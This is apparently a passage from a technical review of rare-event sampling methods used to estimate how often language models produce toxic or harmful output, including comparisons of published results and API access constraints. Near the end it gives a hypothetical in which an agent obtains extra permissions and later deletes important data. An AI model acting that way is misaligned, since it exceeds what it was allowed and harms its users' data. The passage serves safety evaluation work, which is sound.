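The AAA example shows why. The score is again 1 for a text of only A's and 0 otherwise. With this score in the proposal, the sampler always draws A, and each step multiplies the weight by 0.1. A single particle ends with weight 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is exactly the base model's probability of AAA. Resampling twenty such particles would change nothing, because they are all identical. If the proposal is the base model instead, with the same score, none of the twenty particles ends as AAA in about a third of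 runs.

The gain therefore comes from information about how a partial text is likely to end. A sampler can use this information in the proposal, before it draws a token, or in resampling, afterwards. An altered copy of the model uses it in the proposal, because its token probabilities already favour texts that lead to the behaviour.

Using the information before sampling each token wastes fewer tokens but requires a score for every possible next token. The twist network in the toxic-story test produces all these scores at once. A separate classifier would have to run about 50,000 times per step, whereas resampling needs only one classifier run per particle.

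Resampling still helps when the proposal lacks some of the information in the weights. It raised the score in Loula and colleagues' goal-inference task, for example, where the proposal used the grammar but the plan simulation affected only the weights.

### Learning a score for something that hardly ever happens

Yang and colleagues object that the ideal score is as hard to compute as the probability of the behaviour. The ideal score for a partial text is the chance that the base model goes on to show the behaviour. For the empty text, that chance is Z, the probability being estimated. A network could learn the score from examples of the behaviour, but ordinary sampling hardly ever produces any. Yang and colleagues add that for yes/no events, both Zhao and colleagues' twists and Angell and colleagues' steered copies depend on such examples.

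This is a serious problem for very rare events, but a sampler can work with much rougher scores than the ideal ones. Errors that multiply every score by the same factor do no harm. In the AAA example, a score of 1 for every promising text was good enough, even though the true chances of success were 0.01 after one token and 0.1 after two.

Zhao and colleagues also trained their twists without exact samples of toxic stories. They drew stories with the twists learned so far, weighted them by the true potential, and trained on the weighted stories. This worked for toxic stories, but for a much rarer yes/no event, every weight might be zero at the start, leaving nothing to learn from.

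### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, dates from 1996, when researchers introduced it to simulate how proteins bind to each other. It draws every token from the base model and needs only a rough way of grouping partial texts:

1. Start with N particles, each holding only the prompt and a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend every particle with the base model to the next checkpoint, a fixed number of tokens later. The weights stay the same.
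3. Sort the partial texts into bins, so that texts in the same bin have similar prospects of showing the behaviour.
4. Share the N places equally among the occupied bins. Fill each bin's places by drawing from its texts in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are complete, skipping steps 3 and 4 at the end. The estimate is the total weight of the texts that show the behaviour.

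Suppose we run this on the AAA example with twenty particles, resampling after each of the first two tokens, with one bin for texts of only A's and another for the rest. If two particles draw A as their first token, the A bin has a total weight of 0.1. It gets ten of the twenty places, so each copy weighs 0.01. If one of those ten draws a second A, the AA text gets ten copies, each with weight 0.001. If one of these draws a third A, the estimated probability of AAA is 0.001.

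| Method, with twenty texts or particles | Chance of finding AAA | Standard deviation of the estimate, relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole texts | 2% | 7.1 |
| Weighted Ensemble | 37% | 2.1 |
| SMC | 68% | 1.4 |

SMC does better here because it deletes the failed texts, while Weighted Ensemble keeps half its particles on them. This advantage depends on the score being right. In the earlier example of a misleading score, SMC cut the share of particles that open with A from 10% to about 1%. Weighted Ensemble with one bin for each opening gives A half the particles, because it divides them evenly between the bins and doesn't need the user to say which bin is more promising.

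The weighted particles in SMC represent the base model's distribution multiplied by the score, whereas those in Weighted Ensemble always represent the base model's own distribution. Resampling in Weighted Ensemble only changes how many particles are in each region.

### Choosing the bins

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. As with Ẑ, this is because the total weight of each text's copies equals, on average, the weight of the original.

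Bad bins do increase the variance, however. Liu and colleagues show that, apart from a term for the first stretch of text, the variance with many particles is 1/N times a sum over bins and checkpoints of

(π² / α) · (U + V).

Here π is the probability that a base-model text falls in the bin, and α is the share of particles the bin receives. V is the variance in the chance of success across the bin's texts, and U is the average variance that the next stretch of text adds. A bin that mixes promising and hopeless texts has a high V. The sum is smallest when each bin's α is proportional to π√(U + V). In the AAA example, the failed texts have no chance of success, so their ideal share is zero. Equal shares are a reasonable default when U and V are unknown.

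At the early checkpoints, Liu and colleagues bin texts by the model's internal activations, grouping similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They don't use the classifier's score at this stage because it measures how toxic the text already is, and nearly all texts look harmless early in a story. At a preset checkpoint, they switch to the classifier's score. The activations don't have to predict the probability of toxicity, as long as texts with similar activations are about equally likely to become toxic.

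### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting also copies promising particles and drops others, but it raises a severity threshold instead of extending the text. It starts with complete samples, discards those that score below the threshold, and copies the rest. It then randomly changes the copies without letting their scores fall below the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher one. The estimated probability of the event is the product of the survival rates, so if a tenth of the particles survive at each level, six levels reach an event of probability 10^-6.

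Parulekar and Liu apply this to a model's internal activations, using gradients to guide the random moves. Unlike SMC and Weighted Ensemble, their method estimates how often a random input makes one particular token the model's most probable next token. If a model gives a harmful token a probability of 10^-6 after some prompt, users who sample from the model will see that token about once in a million attempts. Parulekar and Liu would not count this prompt as a failure, because some other token is more probable.

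| | SMC | Weighted Ensemble | Parulekar and Liu's splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each particle is | A partial text | A partial text | The activations for one input |
| Particles change by | Adding tokens from a proposal | Adding tokens from the base model | Small random moves |
| Selection | In proportion to weight | Equal numbers per bin | Discard low scores, copy the rest |
| Source of randomness | The model's output | The model's output | The input |

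The method is also biased, because its random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's activations, and adding particles can't correct errors in that fit. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the method beat the best existing one on one-layer and four-layer transformers, and the two were nearly level on a two-layer model. The older method could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

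*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also runs SMC through increasingly severe events. Its particles are points in a continuous space, and its probabilities are relative to a reference distribution over that space. Neither method's estimates are directly comparable with the probability that a model misbehaves on a fixed prompt.

### A comparison on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with twisted SMC, which is SMC with learned twist functions, and with a steered copy built using Angell and colleagues' method. TinyStories-33M continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 for a toxic continuation. Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples per run, and the paper reports results over 40 runs.

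The estimates and standard deviations in the table are in units of 10^-5. The gain is the number of ordinary samples needed for the same variance, divided by the number the method used. The paper reports the gain only for Weighted Ensemble. The gains for the other two methods come from the paper's formula, and the figures for ordinary sampling come from the reference probability.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that returned zero | Samples that were hits | Gain |
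|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 0.001% | 1 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| Steered copy | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 45.0% | 0.63 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, classifier score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4 then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |
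| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3 and final layer then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3 then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |

Neither twisted SMC nor the steered copy had lower variance than ordinary sampling. The best version of Weighted Ensemble reduced the variance, but only by a factor of about two, so roughly 31,000 ordinary samples would have matched it. The standard deviation of its estimate was still 1.6 times the true probability.

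The paper emphasises how close each mean is to the reference, with errors of 1.0% to 4.3% for the three versions that use activations, 10.5% for twisted SMC and 34.7% for the steered copy. These differences are mostly noise. With 40 runs, the standard error of the mean is about 25% of the reference for the best version and 55% for twisted SMC. The reference is based on only 13 toxic stories, so it has an error of about 28%. All the methods are unbiased in theory, so their spread is a better measure of quality than their mean.

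There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and switching point, and the gain of 2.16 comes from one of the best. The percentages of Weighted Ensemble runs that returned zero are all multiples of 1/34, not 1/40, so the number of runs is unclear.

A method can find many examples of a rare behaviour and still estimate its probability poorly. With bins based only on the classifier's score, 97.3% of the sampled stories were toxic, more than with any other method, but the probability estimates were worse than those from ordinary sampling.

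The effective sample size did not reflect this. It was between 732 and 764 for every method except random bins. That many independent, equally weighted hits would give an error of about 4%, but the standard deviations ranged from 160% to 390% of the true value. In the particle methods, many of the hits probably descend from a few early texts. Random bins had the highest effective sample size, 4,085, even though 91% of those runs found no hits.

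### Tests on a larger model

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, running each method five times with 1,024 samples per run. The table shows the mean estimates and their reported spreads, in percent, for the three requests in the paper's main results. The column for ordinary sampling shows a reference estimate from 10,000 samples and the standard deviation expected with 1,024 samples.

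| Request | Ordinary sampling | Twisted SMC | Steered copy | Weighted Ensemble, score only | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 ± 0.50 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.23 ± 0.52 |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79 ± 0.60 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 3.19 ± 0.76 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 ± 0.16 | 0 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |

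The first two events aren't rare. In 1,024 ordinary samples, we would expect about 27 harmful answers to the disinformation request and 39 to the hate request, which is enough for a decent estimate. Weighted Ensemble with activations came closer to the reference than the other methods tested, but its estimates varied at least as much as those from ordinary sampling.

Twisted SMC and the steered copy performed so badly here that they may not have been set up well. On the first two requests, both produced harmful answers less often than the unaltered model, although they are meant to produce them more often. On the third, twisted SMC found no harmful answers in five runs, while the same total number of ordinary samples would contain about 13 on average. But in Angell and colleagues' own tests, steered copies clearly beat ordinary sampling.

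Weighted Ensemble's spread on the illegal-goods request was less than half that of ordinary sampling. This may reflect a real advantage, but it may also be luck, because there were only five runs and the average effective sample size was only 1.6, which would normally imply an error of about 80%.

### Why twisted SMC looked better in the first test

Twisted SMC did very well in Zhao and colleagues' test on toxic stories but poorly in Liu and colleagues', although both used TinyStories-33M and events of broadly similar rarity. This is partly because the teams measured success differently. Zhao and colleagues used log Ẑ, where an estimate of zero has infinite error and an estimate ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low. Liu and colleagues used variance, which hardly penalises zeros but heavily penalises large overestimates.

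For example, twisted SMC's mean and standard deviation in the cabinet story are what we would get if 39 runs returned 0.7 × 10^-5 and one returned 28 × 10^-5. The 39 low runs would be within a factor of two of the truth, and the one overestimate would account for almost all the variance. Ordinary sampling can't come that close with 14,336 samples, because a run with no hits returns zero and a run with one hit returns 7 × 10^-5, which is 5.6 times too high. Someone who could do only one run might well prefer twisted SMC, despite its higher variance.

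Yang and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the error, measured in powers of ten, which gives yet another ranking. This measure is infinite for any method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs. Only the best version of Weighted Ensemble, which returns zero in 2.9% of runs, would have a finite score. The next best would exceed the 5% limit by about one run.

The quality of the twists probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues' two bounds nearly met, which is good evidence that their twists suited that prompt. Their particle counts exclude the compute used to train the twists, and that training is worthwhile only if the user needs many samples for the same event.

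### When the definition of the behaviour widens

Safety teams sometimes change what they count as harmful after collecting samples. With Weighted Ensemble, they can apply the new definition to the finished texts and add up the weights again. The new estimate is also unbiased, because the weighted texts still represent the base model.

A proposal built for the old definition of an event may rarely produce the texts that a new definition adds. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal proposal for the old event never produces them, so reusing its samples gives an estimate that is too low. Real proposals usually give these texts some probability, which can keep the estimate unbiased in theory, but most runs will still give estimates that are too low. The same under-coverage affects altered copies.

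The test used a story about a rhinoceros, with the toxicity threshold lowered from 5 to 3 after sampling. The estimates are in units of 10^-5.

| Method | Threshold 5 (original) | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.39 | 6.58 | 12.2 | 28.9 |
| Twisted SMC | 4.72 | 5.53 | 7.65 | 11.3 |
| Steered copy | 4.53 | 5.25 | 7.79 | 12.1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 4.41 | 6.95 | 11.8 | 33.0 |
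| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4 then score | 4.23 | 6.77 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

All the methods were close at the original threshold. At a threshold of 3, twisted SMC and the steered copy captured only about 30% of the added probability. This shortfall is much larger than the error in the reference, which is about 6% at that threshold.

A team that expects the definition to widen can build its proposal for the broadest version from the start. The samples will then cover every narrower definition too, though with fewer hits for each. If the new event is unrelated to the old one, Weighted Ensemble's old bins are no better than random bins for estimating it, and random bins did worse than ordinary sampling.

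### Which approach suits which behaviour

If ordinary sampling produces a few dozen examples of the behaviour with the available compute, neither approach is necessary. For rarer behaviour, the choice depends largely on whether the behaviour develops gradually. Suppose an event of probability 10^-6 requires six steps, each with probability 0.1, and the partial text shows how many steps the model has completed. A particle sampler that draws from the base model can copy the successful texts after each step, so each stage only requires sampling an event of probability 0.1.

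Now suppose the same event depends on a single token of probability 10^-6. Resampling can't help before that token appears, so the base model still needs about a million attempts to produce it. An altered copy of the model can raise the token's probability to one half and give each hit a weight of 2 × 10^-6. The token's position in the text makes no difference. A twist function in the proposal could do the same, if the token had been found during training.

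Altered copies help most with events close to this second kind, in which a model has to write one very unlikely token. After training, Yang and colleagues' copies of GPT-2 needed only 128 samples per estimate for events rarer than 10^-7, with a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of about 16. Their main comparisons don't include a particle sampler, and Liu and colleagues' don't include a trained copy, so it is unknown how much the two methods differ.

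Particle methods suit long texts better than whole-sequence reweighting does, provided the partial text gives useful signs of whether the rare behaviour will occur. In Weighted Ensemble, the base model writes every token, which avoids the uneven weights that altered copies of the model produce on long texts. Each resampling step makes the early parts of the surviving texts less varied, so a few widely spaced checkpoints may work better than many. Altered copies remain an option if they can switch back to the base model early.

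Both approaches have difficulty with behaviour that takes several different forms. An altered copy tends to miss the same form in every run, so repeated runs give similar wrong answers. A particle sampler with fair scores loses forms by chance, so separate runs tend to find different ones, and the differences between runs are a sign that forms are being missed. With misleading scores, it can also miss the same form every time. Weighted Ensemble keeps at least one particle in every occupied bin, which protects forms that fall into different bins, but one form can still displace another in the same bin.

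A user who only wants an example can choose whichever method produces the most hits, even if its weights are useless. In the cabinet story, that was Weighted Ensemble with the classifier's score, the version with a gain of 0.38. A user who wants a probability should repeat the whole procedure several times and report the spread and the share of runs that return zero. They should also test the method on a more common version of the behaviour, such as one with a lower toxicity threshold, where ordinary sampling can provide the right answer for comparison.

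## What access to the model each method needs

The methods in the last section need very different kinds of access. Weighted Ensemble worked best when it had access to the model's internal activations, but many outside evaluators see only the text that a company's service returns. A particle sampler's incremental weight determines what access it needs. This weight is p0/q for the new token times the ratio of the new score to the old one.

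If the base model writes every token, p0/q is 1, and the user can compute the ratio of scores from the text. The sampler then only needs the model to continue a partial text that the user chooses, and doesn't need token probabilities.

If a separate proposal model generates the tokens, the user needs each token's log-probability under both the proposal and the base model. The user normally runs the proposal and so has its log-probabilities. But the base model also has to score the proposal's tokens, and a service that reports log-probabilities only for its own output can't provide those scores.

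Some proposals require the probability of every possible next token. When Zhao and colleagues build twists into the proposal, the weight contains the sum of p0(v | sₜ₋₁) · ψₜ(sₜ₋₁, v) over every token v in the vocabulary. Power-SMC, the particle sampler of Azizi and colleagues, uses a similar sum, of p0(v | sₜ₋₁)^α.

A power sampler can avoid the sum by drawing tokens at temperature 1. The weight is then p0(xₜ | sₜ₋₁)^(α−1), which requires only the probability of the token drawn, but the weights vary more between particles. In the earlier example with openings of probability 0.6 and 0.4 and α = 2, every particle had weight 0.52 after the first token. At temperature 1, each particle would have weight 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the opening drawn, with an expected value of 0.52.

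| Method | What the user needs from the base model |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, best-of-N, counting examples | Finished texts |
| SMC with the base model as proposal | Continuations of a chosen partial text |
| Weighted Ensemble, bins from a classifier's score | Continuations of a chosen partial text |
| Power sampling at temperature 1 | Continuations, and the log-probability of each token drawn |
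| Reweighting texts from another model | Log-probabilities for text the base model didn't write |
| SMC speculative decoding (described below) | Log-probabilities for text the base model didn't write, and continuations |
| Twists in the proposal, Power-SMC | The probability of every possible next token |
| Weighted Ensemble, bins from activations | Continuations and internal activations |
| Reweighting texts from a steered copy | Control over the activations, and log-probabilities |
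| Reweighting texts from a trained copy | The weights |

### Training a twist and using it

Training a twist function can require less access than using it. Zhao and colleagues' contrastive method raises the twist ψ on samples from the target and lowers it on samples from p0 · ψ. If both sets of samples are drawn from the base model and reweighted, the importance weights are φ for the target and ψ for p0 · ψ. Neither weight involves token probabilities, so an evaluator could train a separate twist network using only sampled texts and their scores.

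A simpler method, FUDGE, also needs only text. It trains a classifier to predict, from a partial text, whether the base model's completion will qualify. On the graded toxic-story task, however, its twists gave a worse proposal than contrastive training did, with a KL divergence of the target from the proposal of 2.00 compared with 1.07.

A trained twist needs only the sampled text if it is used just to guide resampling. Using it in the proposal also requires the base model's probability for every possible next token, because the two are combined. If the final score comes from a separate classifier, running it on every candidate for the last token would be too slow. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a learned approximation, ψ, in the proposal and correct for it by including φ/ψ in the weight, where φ is the classifier's score.

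A twist network that reads the base model's activations needs access to them during both training and sampling. A separate network can work from text, but it must share the base model's vocabulary if it scores next tokens.

An evaluator could train a twist on texts from an open model and use it to resample texts from a closed one. A poor match would make the sampler less efficient, but the estimate of Z would stay unbiased as long as the twist never assigned zero to a text that could still qualify.

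### When only the top few probabilities are available

Some services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, such as the top 20. Omitting the rest makes the sum over the vocabulary too small, but how much this matters depends on the target.

For power sampling, the error from missing tokens can be tiny. Suppose the top 20 tokens have a total probability of 0.95 and the least likely of them has probability 0.002. No missing token can be more probable than that. With α = 4, the missing part of the sum is therefore at most 0.05 × 0.002³, or 4 × 10^-10, which is less than four millionths of the total. With α = 2, the error can reach about 0.2% per token. Over 1,000 tokens with the same probabilities, the error could compound to a factor of about eight.

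For rare behaviour, the tokens missing from the list may be the ones that matter most. Suppose a token of probability 10^-5 leads to the behaviour half the time, while the top 20 tokens, which have almost all the probability, lead to it once in ten million texts. The behaviour's true probability is about 5.1 × 10^-6, but the top 20 tokens contribute only 10^-7. A sampler that draws only from the list would therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of about 50. Repeated runs would not reveal the error, because every run would miss the same token.

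The user can remove the bias by drawing some tokens, say a tenth, from the base model and the rest from the listed tokens reweighted by the twist. An unlisted token can come only from the base model, so its factor p0/q is exactly 10, and the user doesn't need to know its probability. The estimate is then unbiased but still not accurate. In the example, the sampler would choose the important token only once in a million draws, so most runs would still give the low answer.

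### A small model as proposal for a large one

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposal to make a large model generate text faster. The potential is 1 for every text, so the target is the large model's own distribution. A small draft model proposes most of the tokens.

This method modifies speculative decoding, in which a draft model writes a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than writing them one by one. The large model accepts or rejects each token by a random test and discards everything after the first rejection. The output has exactly the large model's distribution, but a poor draft wastes much of the work.

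In SMC speculative decoding, N particles replace the single text. Each round works as follows:

1. The draft model adds K tokens to every particle.
2. The large model scores all these tokens in one pass and adds one more token of its own to each particle.
3. The sampler multiplies each particle's weight by the large model's probability for the K tokens divided by the draft model's.
4. If the effective sample size is too low, the sampler resamples.

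Each round adds K + 1 tokens to every particle because the program never rejects a token. At the end, it picks one text with probability proportional to its weight.

The extra particles are almost free at first. When a GPU generates one token at a time, it spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle. While there is idle capacity, the theoretical speed-up over ordinary generation is

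(K + 1) / (ρK + 1),

where ρ is the draft model's size divided by the large model's. With a 1-billion-parameter draft for an 8-billion-parameter model and K = 16, this is about 5.7, whatever the number of particles. In the paper's example, the GPU reaches its limit at about 295 tokens per pass. Eight particles use 136 of these, so two users fit, but a third would slow everyone down. Emara and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't yet reach the theoretical speeds.

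With a 1-billion-parameter draft model for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four GPUs, the method generated 342 tokens per second, 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation and 2.36 times as fast as an optimised version of speculative decoding. Tests on mathematics, coding and instruction following used smaller pairs of models on one GPU. In these tests, the method was 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast as speculative decoding when its accuracy had to be within 3 percentage points of speculative decoding's. Allowing a loss of up to 10 points raised the maximum to 3.4 times.

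The abstract reports a 5.2-fold speed-up alongside accuracy within 3% of the large model's, but the speed-up comes from a speed test on chat conversations, and some settings in the accuracy plots lose up to 15%. The paper's error bounds cover a single round and don't show how errors accumulate over a long text.

Good benchmark accuracy is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token that has probability 10^-4 under the large model and 10^-6 under the draft model. If the draft model generates that position, a run with eight particles will include the token only about 8 times per million runs, so the program will output it at least 12 times less often than it should. A safety test that uses this method for speed should estimate the behaviour's rate from the weights and Ẑ rather than by counting the returned texts.

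### What commercial services allow

OpenAI restricts log-probabilities on its reasoning models. As of November 2026, developers can use the settings for log-probabilities, temperature and top_p (which limits sampling to the most likely tokens) only if they set the reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", so they can't return log-probabilities.

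GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, so the restriction doesn't apply to them when reasoning is off. But an evaluator who turns off reasoning is testing a different system from the one that answers with reasoning on, and the two may misbehave at different rates.

OpenAI's API accepts requests for the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens per position. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for 20 with GPT-4.1 nano. But a user in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reports that on the GPT-5.4 series, requesting alternative tokens caused an error and only the sampled token's log-probability was available. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, as of April 2026, notes that support for settings varies between models. An evaluator should therefore test the exact model before designing a study around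 it.

Even where log-probabilities are available, they cover only text the model has just written. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists a log-probability field for output text but none for input text. Users therefore can't simply submit text from their own draft model or altered copy for OpenAI's model to score.

Continuing a partial answer is also a problem, because the same reference describes assistant messages in the input as the model's replies from earlier interactions. If a user sends half an answer, the model treats it as a previous message and starts a new one. OpenAI's older Completions interface continues raw text, but as of October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that interface as unsupported for the model. Fine-tuning is also unsupported, which rules out using a trained copy.

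As of October 2025, Anthropic told users that Claude would continue a partial answer they supplied, a feature called "prefill", if extended thinking was off. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the newest models, including Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, no longer supported this. A user's error log from 20 June 2026, in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, contains the message "This model does not support assistant message prefill." Later Claude models may differ.

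Users can run an open-weight model themselves, which gives them every kind of access in the table. For example, Emara and colleagues built their sampler by modifying SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

### Problems when resuming a text

A service that can continue a partial text may still sample the continuation from the wrong distribution. One cause is that the service may split the text into different tokens from the ones the model generated. For example, if the model generated "unhelp" as "un" and "help", but the service splits it into "unh" and "elp" when the text is sent back, the model may give the ending "ful" a different probability.

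Spaces cause similar trouble because many tokens begin with one. If a partial text already ends in a space, the usual token for the next word would add a second. Anthropic's prefill rejected texts that ended in a space. Users who run the model themselves can avoid both problems by passing token IDs instead of text. Others can reduce them by resampling only at places such as line breaks.

Estimates also depend on sampling settings, so an estimate made at one temperature doesn't apply at another. In the AAA example, suppose the only alternative to A is a single token with probability 0.9. At temperature 0.7, the probability of A falls from 0.1 to about 0.042, so the probability of AAA falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 14,000. If the evaluator wants to know what users of a service will experience, p0 should be the model with that service's settings, including any that the company doesn't disclose.

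Hidden reasoning adds another difficulty, because the next token depends on text the user can't read. As of September 2026, OpenAI could return the reasoning in encrypted form for the user to send back in a later turn. An evaluator who copies a conversation should copy the encrypted reasoning with it. The scores can use only the visible text, which may make them less informative but doesn't bias the estimate.

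Resending long texts is expensive. If an evaluator runs 32 conversations of 20 turns and the model writes 1,000 tokens per turn, the output costs $32 at the October 2026 prices for GPT-6 Astra. Resending each conversation at every turn adds about $61 without a cache and about $13 with one, excluding the user's messages and any reasoning. The cost of resending grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so resampling after every token through such a service would be impractical.

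When the model runs on the user's own hardware, particles that begin with the same text can share the cached vectors for that text. In Emara and colleagues' program, this made the cache 72% smaller with eight particles.

### What an evaluator can do with text alone

If the service returns only finished answers, an evaluator can still find examples of misbehaviour and estimate its probability by counting, but cost limits how many answers they can sample. At GPT-6 Astra's half-price batch rate, a million 200-token answers would cost $5,000, excluding prompts and hidden reasoning, and would contain about ten examples of a behaviour with probability 10^-5.

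The evaluator can't use importance sampling with a different prompt. A reworded request may produce harmful answers much more often, but estimating how often the original request produces them requires each answer's probability under both prompts. Asking the model in a new message to finish a half-written answer has the same problem, because it also changes the prompt.

Particle methods can be used in conversations and agent tasks without access to log-probabilities. Each particle is a whole transcript. The model writes its next turn as it normally would, and the evaluator can resample the transcripts between turns.

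Suppose an agent obtains extra permissions during the first half of a run 1% of the time, and 1% of the runs where it does so end with it deleting important data in the second half. The evaluator runs the first half 500 times, which gives about five runs with extra permissions. The evaluator then copies these to get back to 500 and runs the second half of each, which gives about five deletions. The estimated probability is 5/500 × 5/500 = 10^-4, with a relative error of roughly 65%. With the same computation, the evaluator could do 500 complete runs without copying, but these would have only about a 5% chance of including a deletion.

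To copy a particle, the evaluator must also copy the agent's environment, including its files and the state of its tools. If some of that state is on an outside website, an exact copy may be impossible.

This approach can't help with misbehaviour that develops within a single turn. A company could let evaluators study such misbehaviour without releasing the model's weights by allowing them to continue partial answers, with the hidden reasoning included in encrypted form. Evaluators could then run SMC or Weighted Ensemble with their own classifiers. To use altered proposals, they would also need the company to score text that its model didn't write.
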